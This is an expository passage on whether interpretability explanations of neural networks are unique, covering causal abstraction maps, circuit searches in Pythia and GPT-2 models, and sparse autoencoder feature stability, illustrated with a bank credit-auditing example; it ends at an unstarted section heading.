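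Most research uses linear maps, based on the hypothesis that networks store information linearly. The evidence for this is mixed. Geiger and colleagues know of no pre-trained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But they describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that use a pattern's direction to store a symbol's identity and the pattern's size to store the symbol's place in the sequence. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence against linearity is strong, and cite language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle.

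### How a free map fits the wrong algorithm

The bank's flag for inconsistent job records had two formulas, the cancelling formula "(P or T) and not (P and T)" and the detector formula "(P and not T) or (T and not P)". In the invented network, M was the average of P and T, N was "P and T", and the network flagged an applicant if 2M − 2N was above 0.5. Suppose M now gives the tax record slightly more weight, so that M = 0.50 × P + 0.51 × T.

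| Records that show a job | M | N | 2M − 2N | Flag | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 1 |
| tax only | 0.51 | 0 | 1.02 | yes | 2 |
| payroll only | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | yes | 3 |
| both | 1.01 | 1 | 0.02 | no | 4 |

The network still runs the cancelling formula in any ordinary sense, and an identity map matches the network to it perfectly. But a flexible enough map can match the network to the detector formula just as well.

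The detector formula has two variables, "P and not T" and "T and not P". We reserve one coordinate for each, and the map sets both to the applicant's code from the last column. An applicant with neither record becomes (1, 1), and one with only a payroll record becomes (3, 3). If we copy the value of "P and not T" from the payroll-only run into the run for the applicant with neither record, we get (3, 1), a pair that no applicant produces.

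To continue the run, the map has to translate (3, 1) back into values of M and N, which we are free to choose. The detector formula raises a flag for (3, 1), so we choose M = 0.6 and N = 0, which gives 1.2 and a flag. The opposite swap produces (1, 3), for which the formula raises no flag, so we choose M = 0.1 and N = 0, which gives 0.2 and no flag. If we choose suitable values for all twelve mixed pairs, the accuracy is perfect, but only because we put the formula's answers into the map.

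No linear map can do this. Suppose we copy "T and not P" from the applicant with neither record into the runs for the two applicants with one record each. The detector formula then flags the payroll-only applicant but not the tax-only one. The tax-only state is exactly 1.02 times the payroll-only state, and the donor's state is zero, so after the swap any linear map gives a tax-only result that is 1.02 times the payroll-only result. If the payroll-only result is above 0.5, the tax-only result is too.

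Sutter and colleagues proved that free maps work in general, under five assumptions:

- One could list the possible inputs one after another, as one can with texts or digital images.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different internal states.
- At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
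- The network solves the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the task, there is a reversible map under which the algorithm matches the network perfectly on swaps. The algorithm and the network must solve the same task, a condition that is lost when the result is shortened to "any algorithm fits any network."

The proof uses the same trick as the example, one layer at a time. The map puts a complete code for the input in every coordinate, so any variable can be worked out from any one coordinate. Swaps create new combinations of codes, but these could still all be listed. Each output has more internal states that produce it than any list could contain, so there is always an unused state with the right output for each new combination.

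The layer in the previous section's network does lose information. M was 0.5 and N was 0 for both the tax-only and the payroll-only applicant, so their internal states were identical. No map of that layer, even an unrestricted one, can recover "P and not T", so the detector formula cannot match. Adding 0.01 to one weight made the match possible, even though the network does not use the resulting difference.

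### What free maps do in experiments

A map may exist even if no software can learn it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on real networks, starting with a task about two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One candidate algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. Another computes only the left-hand pair's comparison as a separate step.

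The networks were small, with three layers of sixteen neurons, and got over 99% of answers right. With linear maps, the accuracy of both algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables are in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

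A third algorithm, which copies the first object and does the rest in one step, stayed near 50% with every map. The map could fit this algorithm on 1,000 training examples, with over 99% accuracy on those examples, but not on 1.28 million. The network's internal states probably contained the information, since the researchers found no two inputs with the same state, but the map lacked the capacity to use it.

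They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to a bakery. Ben gave a cake to". The right continuation is "Anna". The candidate algorithm records whether the giver is the person named first or second, then outputs the other name. Only the two largest models learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the models had random weights. After training, the alignment was somewhat worse for the two small models, even though they hadn't learned the task.

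A model that can't do a task can still match an algorithm for it perfectly. The score counts only runs with a swap, and after a swap the map helps determine which state the rest of the model receives. The map can therefore solve the task itself if the model has passed on enough information about the sentence.

The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A linear map's accuracy rose with the model's and came close to perfect only at the end, whereas a non-linear map with eight layers was almost perfect throughout. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. They add that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may also have learned part of the task.

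In the most telling experiment, Sutter and colleagues chose the algorithm each network would use. The logic was like that of a bank that refuses applicants who have missed a payment and also have either high debt or no job. A system could compute this as "(missed payment and high debt) or (missed payment and no job)" or as "missed payment and (high debt or no job)". The researchers trained one network to hold the intermediate results of the longer formula in its second layer, and another to hold those of the shorter one. Linear maps gave perfect accuracy for the correct formula in both networks, but only about 75% and 65% for the wrong one. With non-linear maps, the wrong formula scored almost as well as the correct one in one network, and both formulas scored perfectly in the other.

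An auditor using non-linear maps therefore could not have told which formula a network had learned. The experiment is less reassuring about linear maps than it looks, because the training had put each variable into its own neurons, which guaranteed that it could be recovered with a linear map. Ordinary networks are not guaranteed to separate variables in this way.

### Does every network run every algorithm?

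Philosophers had already met a similar problem. On a simple view of computation, an object runs a program if one can match the object's successive states to the program's. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this view makes running a program trivial, because even a rock runs almost any program if the matching is unrestricted enough. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a program's state has parts, and that the causal relations between those parts must have counterparts in the object.

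Causal abstraction is a precise version of that reply. Geiger and colleagues read the theorem as a stronger triviality argument against causal abstraction, but they accept the argument's conclusion. If a map gives an analyst full control over a network in terms of an algorithm's variables, they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, however contrived the map. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much.

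Their reason is that people usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs, or after further training, and rarely want to understand only one fixed set of inputs and outputs. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces are alike in the same way. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we should expect it to succeed when arrows replace the faces. An algorithm is a good explanation if it supports predictions like this, which requires a map that treats new inputs as the network would. The free map for the bank's flag doesn't do this, because it is a table of sixteen pairs of codes with no entry for an applicant whose tax record is still pending.

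This account of explanation is reasonable, but it creates a problem for auditing. If the cancelling and detector formulas both count as implemented, saying that the system implements one algorithm does not rule out its rivals. An auditor's report would also need evidence that the algorithm predicts new cases.

Sutter and colleagues provide some of that evidence by repeating the test on the 410-million-parameter model with different names in the training and test sentences. The non-linear map now failed on the random model but still worked perfectly on the trained one, so its earlier success on the random model depended on having seen the names. Geiger and colleagues go further, writing that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the contrived maps. That was true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but the same kind of network learned the maps for most of the other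 algorithms.

Generalisation is therefore a useful but limited test. Changing the names distinguished a trained network from a random one, but the researchers tried only one algorithm on that task, so they could not compare two algorithms for the same network. In the experiment with the built-in formulas, the non-linear maps for the right and wrong formulas both worked on new examples from the same source as the training examples. To choose between algorithms, an auditor would need new kinds of input on which the two maps give different results.

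### Misleading directions

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove every false match. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that swapping part of a linear space can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, while the analyst believes the swap controls the variable of interest.

For example, suppose neuron F is 1 if an applicant has missed a payment. Neuron D records the same fact, but no later part of the system uses D. Neuron E is 0 for every applicant. The system refuses a loan if F + 2E is above 0.5, so in ordinary use all refusals depend on F.

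In ordinary use E is always 0, so decisions depend only on F, and deleting neurons D and E would change none of them. Swap tests can still make the two neurons look important. Suppose an analyst rotates D and E by 45 degrees and tests the coordinate (D + E)/√2. Copying its value from an applicant who missed a payment into the run for one who didn't sets both D and E to 0.5. F + 2E is then 0 + 1 = 1, and the system refuses the application. The reverse swap sets E to −0.5, so F + 2E is 1 − 1 = 0, and the system approves. Every swap has the predicted effect, so the analyst concludes that the system stores missed payments in this mixture of D and E.

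Wu and colleagues replied the same year. They argued that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on what one means by a cause. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the paper it answers. Sutter and colleagues report that Jørgensen and colleagues also made the point about causes.

The definition of a cause matters for audits. If a cause is anything whose manipulation changes the output, the mixture of D and E is a cause, and an engineer who only wants to control the system can use it. But it had no part in any actual refusal, so an auditor can't give it to an applicant as the reason. In this example, the auditor could detect the problem simply by recording E during ordinary use, which would show that the swap had moved E to values it never takes.

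### Unique up to a relabelling

A weaker standard than complete uniqueness is identifiability up to an equivalence class. An explanation meets this standard if the evidence narrows the possibilities to a set whose members differ only in specified ways, such as the names or scales of their variables. If those differences don't matter for the purpose, any explanation in the set will do.

Causal representation learning is the field that studies when this is possible. It usually assumes that a few meaningful variables produced the data through an unknown process, and asks what further assumptions would allow an analyst to recover them. Some are necessary. Suppose software compresses an internal state x into a few coordinates r(x) and reconstructs it as q(r(x)). For any reversible mixing a of those coordinates,

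q(a(a⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x)),

so the mixed coordinates a⁻¹(r(x)) allow an equally good reconstruction. As Joshi and colleagues note, one solution might have separate coordinates for speech and music while another blends the two.

The further assumptions typically require data in which the underlying variables change in enough different ways. The analyst can then often recover each variable separately, though in an unknown order and on an unknown scale. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic, which the method will not separate if they always change together in the data. They also argue that different tasks need different degrees of recovery. Steering a model may require only the group of coordinates that holds a concept, while editing a piece of its knowledge requires the individual coordinates. An auditor who wants to report that a system uses income but not ethnicity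 also needs to recover the variables individually.

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) use this approach in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* to find an algorithm without proposing one first. They assume that neurons influence one another through a small number of hidden factors. Their central assumption is that each factor has anchors, meaning at least one neuron that influences only that factor and at least one neuron that is influenced only by that factor.

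Suppose neuron 1 influences neurons 4 and 5, neuron 2 influences neurons 5 and 6, and neuron 3 influences all of 4, 5 and 6. Neither {4, 5} nor {5, 6} contains a smaller one of these sets, so under the anchor assumption each is the set of neurons that one factor influences, and neuron 3 feeds both factors. If neuron 1 were missing, we would see only {5, 6} and {4, 5, 6}, and the factor that neuron 1 fed could influence neuron 4 alone, 4 and 5, 4 and 6, or all three. Saulus and colleagues prove that with anchors, only one pattern of connections to and from the factors fits, apart from the order in which one numbers the factors.

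The values of the factors are harder to pin down. Take a network that follows the bank's formula, in which income and years employed feed a factor

Z = 0.5 × income + 1 × years employed,

and a later neuron computes the shortfall from the pass mark, 20 − Z. An applicant with an income of 30 and two years of employment has Z = 17 and a shortfall of 3. Now describe the same network with Z′ = 2Z + 10, and let the later neuron compute 20 − (Z′ − 10)/2. The applicant has Z′ = 44, and the shortfall is still 3. If we force income to 36, Z becomes 20, Z′ becomes 50, and the shortfall is 0 in both descriptions. No experiment on the three neurons can favour Z over Z′, because the later neuron always undoes the change.

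Saulus and colleagues show that any one-to-one relabelling of a factor's values is undetectable in this way. If the factors depend linearly on the neurons that feed them, or the neurons depend linearly on the factors, only affine changes, which multiply by one constant and add another, remain undetectable. They also mention monotone changes, which may stretch the scale unevenly but either preserve or reverse the order of the values.

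| Allowed change | Example | What every version has in common |
|---|---|---|
| affine | 2Z + 10 | who shares a value, the ranking (perhaps reversed), and the relative sizes of gaps |
| monotone | Z³ | who shares a value, and the ranking (perhaps reversed) |
| any one-to-one change | exchange the values 17 and 25 | who shares a value |

Even with the loosest class, an auditor can report which applicants the factor treats as equal. An applicant with an income of 32 and one year of employment also has Z = 17, so in every version the factor treats a year of employment as worth €2,000 of income. But if any one-to-one change is possible, the auditor would need evidence about the decisions themselves to say that a higher value of the factor means a safer applicant.

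These classes also help determine when two explanations conflict. Relabelling values cannot turn "P or T" into "P and not T", so a method that identified the variables up to relabelling would show which one the network uses.

Saulus and colleagues' software doesn't yet do this reliably. They tested it on artificial systems whose true factors they knew. Where theory predicted recovery up to an affine change, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83. But correlations of around 0.6 to 0.7 were common even when they mixed the factors at random, so 0.83 is weaker evidence of recovery than it seems.

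They also trained five small networks to recognise multiples of 6, and searched the 96 neurons of each for three factors. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number was even. It was much less clear whether the networks used divisibility by 3, which scored 0.32 on a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, compared with at most 0.14 for divisibility by unrelated primes such as 7. The score of 0.32 could mean that the software missed a factor, or that the networks had found some other method that works for numbers up to a million. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations because nobody knew the networks' true factors.

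### Which assumptions an auditor can check

The assumptions that make unrestricted maps uninformative are fairly easy to check, and a deployed system will often satisfy them. Texts and digital images meet the condition on inputs. An auditor can tell from the architecture whether an algorithm would fit. Every layer must also have states that lead to each possible output, which is true of a system that has approved some applicants and refused others. Language models with large vocabularies are less certain to meet this condition, because there may be words that no internal state makes the top choice, though Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare. An auditor can also check whether the system and the algorithm give the same outputs, at least on the cases tested.

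An auditor can check for lost information by running many inputs and looking for identical internal states. Finding two inputs with the same state would help the auditor by ruling out every algorithm that has to tell them apart from that layer onwards. Sutter and colleagues tested 1.28 million inputs at a time, with ten random seeds, and found no identical states. They also proved that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, almost certainly lose no information when their weights are random, if one ignores rounding. But in the third layer of the small networks, the closest pair of states with the same output was about 270 times closer together than the closest pair with different outputs, so a map would have had to magnify tiny differences to use the distinctions that remained.

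The assumptions that restore uniqueness are harder to test. One is that the underlying variables change independently, which the auditor can partly control. If income and savings always rise together in the bank's records, the auditor can submit artificial applications in which only one of them changes. The inputs then vary independently, but the variables inside the network may not, because they may not correspond to income and savings at all.

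Whether a network stores information linearly is harder to test, because the tests that find variables with linear maps already assume that it does. Comparing maps of increasing flexibility gives a hint. If a linear map does well on a trained network and badly on a random one, as in the experiments on Pythia, that gives some support for the assumption. If it does badly on the trained network, either the algorithm is wrong or the network stores its variables in some other way.

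Saulus and colleagues also assume that no important common cause is missing from the data and that influences don't cancel out exactly. An auditor with full access can satisfy the first assumption by recording every neuron. But influences can cancel, as in the network from the previous section where two components always output −1 and +1. The assumption that the network has anchors is the hardest to check, because the software searches only for solutions that have them, so finding anchors in its output is no evidence that the network has any. The analyst also has to tell the software how many factors to look for, and nobody knows that number for a deployed model.

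## Circuits, neuron groups and features in language models

Researchers can't count every explanation of a language model the way they did for small networks. Pythia-1.4B, a fairly small open model, has 80,581 connections between its components, so the number of possible circuits, 2^80,581, has more than 24,000 digits. Researchers instead run a search that returns one circuit, then change something and search again to learn about the alternatives.

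### How a search prunes a network

The components of a language model are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each position. ACDC, a widely used search program, starts with every connection between these components. It tests one connection at a time by replacing the value the connection carries with the value from a corrupted input, which lacks the information the task requires. If the model's output probabilities change by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection.

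The result can depend on the order of the tests. In the credit system from earlier, either A or B is enough to refuse an applicant who has missed a payment. If the program tests A first, it removes A because B still triggers every refusal. It then has to keep B, so it returns "B alone". If it tests B first, it returns "A alone".

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* found a similar effect in GPT-2, an early language model, using the previous section's task, where the model has to supply the right name in a sentence about Anna, Ben and the cake. The researchers ran ACDC several times, changing only the order in which it visited the attention heads within each layer. The resulting circuits averaged 353 connections, but only 174 connections appeared in all of them. A faster program, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients, returned different circuits when the researchers changed only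 the names in the sentences.

### Backup components

Backups are one reason several circuits can be sufficient. In GPT-2, some attention heads copy the right name to the output, and others begin to do so only when researchers disable the first group. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a standard puzzle about causes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway.

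The usual score for a set of components M has the same weakness. It is

effect(M) = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)),

where Y is how strongly the model prefers the right name to the wrong one, a is the sentence, and M(a′) means that the components take their values from an altered sentence a′. In GPT-2, the backup heads scored 0.74 and the main heads only 0.14.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues correct for backup components by holding some later components at their normal values during the test. Suppose a system outputs B₁ + B₂, where B₁ is normally 1 and B₂ is normally 0 but rises to 1 if B₁ is switched off. Switching off B₁ gives 0 + 1, so the output stays at 1 and B₁ seems irrelevant. If we also hold B₂ at 0, the output falls to 0. With this correction, the main heads in GPT-2 scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Analysts rarely know in advance which components to hold, so the method averages over many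 random choices.

Some behaviours may have no compact backup circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search in four models for the circuits that handle animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. After the researchers removed each circuit and searched the remaining connections, the best replacements recovered almost none of the behaviour. The search could have missed a backup spread over many more connections.

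### Circuits with little in common

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that backups can't explain most of the non-uniqueness in language models. The researchers found one circuit for the names task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each circuit preferred the right name every time when all other connections were set to zero. After twenty such searches, 7,382 connections had appeared in at least one circuit and only 11 in all of them.

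The paper concludes that the searches don't converge on a common core. But with only the 11 shared connections, the model still ranked the right name above the wrong one more than 90% of the time, so circuits with low overlap can share the connections that contribute most to the result. The two original circuits also don't seem independent. When the researchers removed the first, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained.

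Three of the 11 connections achieved 86.7% accuracy on their own. Removing any one of these three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to between 31% and 32%. An analyst who tested connections one at a time would have concluded that none mattered. The researchers reply that even these three are dispensable. They split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names and found accurate circuits for each group that used none of the three. Whether a connection is indispensable therefore depends partly on how broadly the analyst defines the behaviour.

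### One task, 75 circuits

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits that look different also compute different things. In their task, the model reads five unrelated words followed by a sixth, then ten other words, then the first five again, and has to supply the sixth. Because the task works the same way with any words, they could use five different sets: four frequency bands, from rarer to more common words, and one set that followed natural word frequencies. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples from each set in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

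In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were larger than those for more common words. In all five models, circuits from different frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. An analyst who compared one circuit for rare words with one for common words might well have reported that the model has a special mechanism for rare words.

To test this idea, Makou and colleagues started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the additions were specialised for rare words, they should have helped mainly with rare words. In Pythia-1.4B, the additions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. In the table, overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them.

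| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Share of circuit accuracy kept by connections found in all five conditions | Benefit of condition-specific connections that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

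The connections found in all five conditions perform poorly alone in the largest model, but those found in at least three of the five recover at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. A likely reason is that the search sometimes replaces a useful connection with an equivalent one, so requiring a connection to appear in all five conditions discards too many useful ones.

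The way researchers score a circuit can hide these differences. Many studies use a coarse score, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component that contributes at least one connection to the circuit. This lets information flow through connections that the search rejected. A strict score keeps only the circuit's own connections. For the connections found in all five conditions, the coarse score was 22 percentage points higher than the strict score in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest. An analyst using the coarse score would have thought a very incomplete circuit was nearly complete.

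Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models in which the first symbol of the prompt determined which of two rules applied, copying an answer from the prompt or recalling one from a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.211. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

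This control is less reassuring than it seems, because copying and recall give different answers to the same prompt, so a circuit that can only copy has to fail at recall. The bank's two formulas for inconsistent job records always give the same answer, so a circuit that ran one formula would pass every transfer test designed for the other. Passing a transfer test shows that a circuit can perform another circuit's task, but doesn't show that both use the same method.

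Swapping internal states provides some further evidence. Makou and colleagues replaced the model's state at the final position with the state from a donor run on words from another band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output matched the donor's answer at least 94% of the time, and donors from the same band gave almost the same result. But these results are from the layer where swapping worked best, which was layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B. By that layer, the state may contain little more than the answer.

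A few results also fit less well with a single computation. Condition-specific connections helped their own condition by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than the others, a small but statistically significant difference in all five models. The difference disappeared when the researchers set the excluded connections to zero instead of using corrupted values, but this also reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, leaving little to measure. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on common words, while circuits found with common words scored 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. When they repeated the core analyses on verb agreement, connections again carried over well, but this asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

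Their more cautious conclusion, that they found no reliable evidence of different computations, is therefore better supported than the title's claim of "one mechanism". They distinguish three sources of variation: instability in the search, several small circuits that each suffice, and a model that really uses several different computations. Their evidence supports the first two and leaves the third open. They recommend running at least three searches and keeping only the connections that most of the searches find.

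### Changing the data and the settings

The 75 circuits came from one program with fixed settings for each model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied both the data and the settings for GPT-2 and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They first measured the exact effect of GPT-2's connections on individual inputs. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half the average effect, and with a fast approximation it often exceeded the average. Scores that vary this much shift when the sample changes, and a small shift across the cut-off adds a connection to the circuit or removes one.

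Redrawing the inputs at random from the same dataset produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.561. Paraphrasing the prompts or generating new datasets gave overlaps of about 0.8. Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. For the task of predicting a year later than the one in the prompt, two settings of the same program returned circuits with 10 and 28 connections. The circuits had only three connections in common, an overlap of 0.086. Both disagreed with the model on about a fifth of the inputs, so neither was clearly better.

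The overlap on the names task was even lower, at 0.071, but this is weaker evidence of non-uniqueness. The circuits for that task disagreed with the model on at least 69% of the inputs, so they may differ from each other simply because they are wrong.

Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, since more data or better approximations might remove some of the variation. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8. None of the Pythia models in the table reached 0.8 even across samples from the same band, although their circuits did equally well on one another's data. The threshold therefore reasonably tests whether a second analyst would list the same connections, but not whether they would describe the same computation.

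Analysts also cannot always resolve the disagreement by choosing the circuit with the highest faithfulness score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size that the same program found for the same task, and reports that a worse circuit can score higher than a better one.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Enumeration is still possible for a small part of a language model. The AI company Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from a model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz examined how many neurons such a change requires, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Each group has 4,096 subsets.

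The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz replaced the values of 12 chosen neurons with their values on the simpler question of who the main character is. An answer flips if the model then ranks the intermediate answer, "Simba", above the final answer, "Scar". Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never flipped an answer.

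| Model | Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped answers for which separate subsets also work | Fewest neurons needed for the Lion King question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 7 |

The third column counts questions for which two non-overlapping subsets of neurons could each flip the answer. This was true for 13 of the 15 answers with the lowest model confidence, but only 4 of the 13 with higher confidence. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data, so the exact split may not replicate.

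Simple arithmetic suggests why confidence would matter. Suppose the model scores "Scar" 3 points above the alternative, and each of four neurons can reduce that lead by 2 points. Any two neurons flip the answer, so the first two and the last two are separate sufficient sets. If the lead is 5 points, flipping the answer takes three neurons, and any two sets of three must overlap. The neurons work the same way in both cases. The effects of the neurons Yavuz studied were also close to additive, so separate sufficient subsets may be parts of one sum rather than rival mechanisms.

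Yavuz's other experiment shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual controls without explaining any particular answer. Qwen3-0.6B had to pick the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question.

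A bank could make the same mistake with a formula that gives every applicant a constant 10 points. Setting the constant to zero would cause many refusals, but the constant can't explain why one applicant was refused and another approved. To detect this mistake, an analyst can replace a component's value with its value for a different applicant. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measure how much removing a circuit damages other tasks, and subtract the average damage from the effect on the task of interest. If removing a circuit destroys 90% of one ability and an average of 60% of several others, its score is 0.3.

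The replacement test gave a different result for the two-step questions, where values from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the model's preference for the right answer, by a median of 85% to 92%. So these neurons carry information that varies between questions, but part of their effect comes from disrupting the answer rather than supplying "Simba". All of these results come from small models, at most 11 two-step questions per model, and neurons that Yavuz selected for their influence.

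### Do learned features recur?

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers describe a model's state with learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a dictionary of features and rebuilds each internal state from a few of them. In a common version, an internal state h becomes

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between h and the rebuilt state ĥ. An auditor might then report that a certain feature was active when the model refused an application.

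That report would be hard to reproduce if another training run produced a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. Two dictionaries for the model Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, had only 30% of their features in common. Two smaller dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features had clear descriptions, so a feature that makes sense to a reader may not appear in another dictionary.

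Different dictionaries can describe the same state equally well. Suppose a state has coordinates (3, 4). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) describes it as 3 of the first and 4 of the second. A dictionary with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) describes it as 5 of the first and none of the second. Both descriptions reconstruct the state exactly. Yet the direction (1, 0) has a similarity of only 0.6 to its closest match in the second dictionary, below the usual cut-off of 0.7, so researchers would count it as missing from that dictionary.

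Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that much of the instability is of this kind. They trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2. On average, a feature from one dictionary reappeared in about 75% of the others, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Although the individual directions of the unstable features were not reproducible across dictionaries, together they covered much the same region of the space of internal states.

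The proportion of stable features also depends on the settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, counted a feature as stable if it reappeared in both of two other training runs. In Pythia-70M, 64% of features were stable when each state could use 64 of them, 56% when it could use 128, and only 3% when it could use 256. At 256, many features were rarely or never active, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies use the same models, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

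Repeated training takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict which features are stable from a single run. Six simple statistics, such as how often a feature is active and how similar it is to its nearest neighbours, ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time. To their surprise, features in crowded parts of the dictionary were more stable than isolated ones. With little extra compute, an auditor could use these statistics as a warning about which features not to rely on, although a predictor trained on Pythia worked on GPT-2 only after the researchers rescaled the statistics.

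Other researchers try to make the dictionaries more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it rebuilt the model's states almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) changed the architecture and training procedure instead. Their version is more stable and rebuilds states more accurately, and they argue that its descriptions are close to identifiable given the learned dictionary.

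These are real improvements, but agreement between dictionaries doesn't show that the model uses their features, because a training procedure could produce the same arbitrary dictionary every time. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite earlier work in which dictionaries trained on networks with random weights produced features with plausible descriptions. An auditor still has to intervene on a feature and check that the decision changes as expected.

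### Different parts or different computations

In the credit system, circuits A and B are different parts that do the same thing, so a letter that gives the missed payment as the reason is correct whichever circuit the analyst found. The bank's two formulas for inconsistent job records, however, are different computations, so an analyst who reports the wrong one misdescribes how the system reached its decision.

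Non-unique computation is therefore the more serious problem when explaining why a system made a decision. Non-unique parts matter more to anyone changing or monitoring the system, such as a bank that removes component A and overlooks component B. Whether they affect an explanation also depends on how precise it is. "The system refused because of a missed payment" doesn't depend on the choice of circuit, but "component A caused the refusal" does.

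Most of the evidence from language models shows that parts are not unique. It is much weaker evidence about computations, because most of the tests compare outputs. Sun and Toneva test more directly whether two models share an algorithm, without specifying the algorithm. They create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then measure whether a model's internal states resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If they can't distinguish the models this way, they count them as equivalent.

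They tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms they built into the networks sorted the list, and two counted its entries. The equivalence score averaged 0.43 within the sorting group but only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. Comparing outputs would miss this difference, because all of the networks solved the task with at least 96% accuracy. But the method relies on knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and for a language model that is often disputed.

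An auditor may still be able to report part of the computation. In Pythia-1.4B, Makou and colleagues identified 25 attention heads that attend from the final position to the earlier word the model has to copy. All 25 were among the components common to all five conditions. The auditor could report that the model finds the answer by attending to that word, without choosing among the fifteen circuits found for that model.

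## What the law asks an explanation to show

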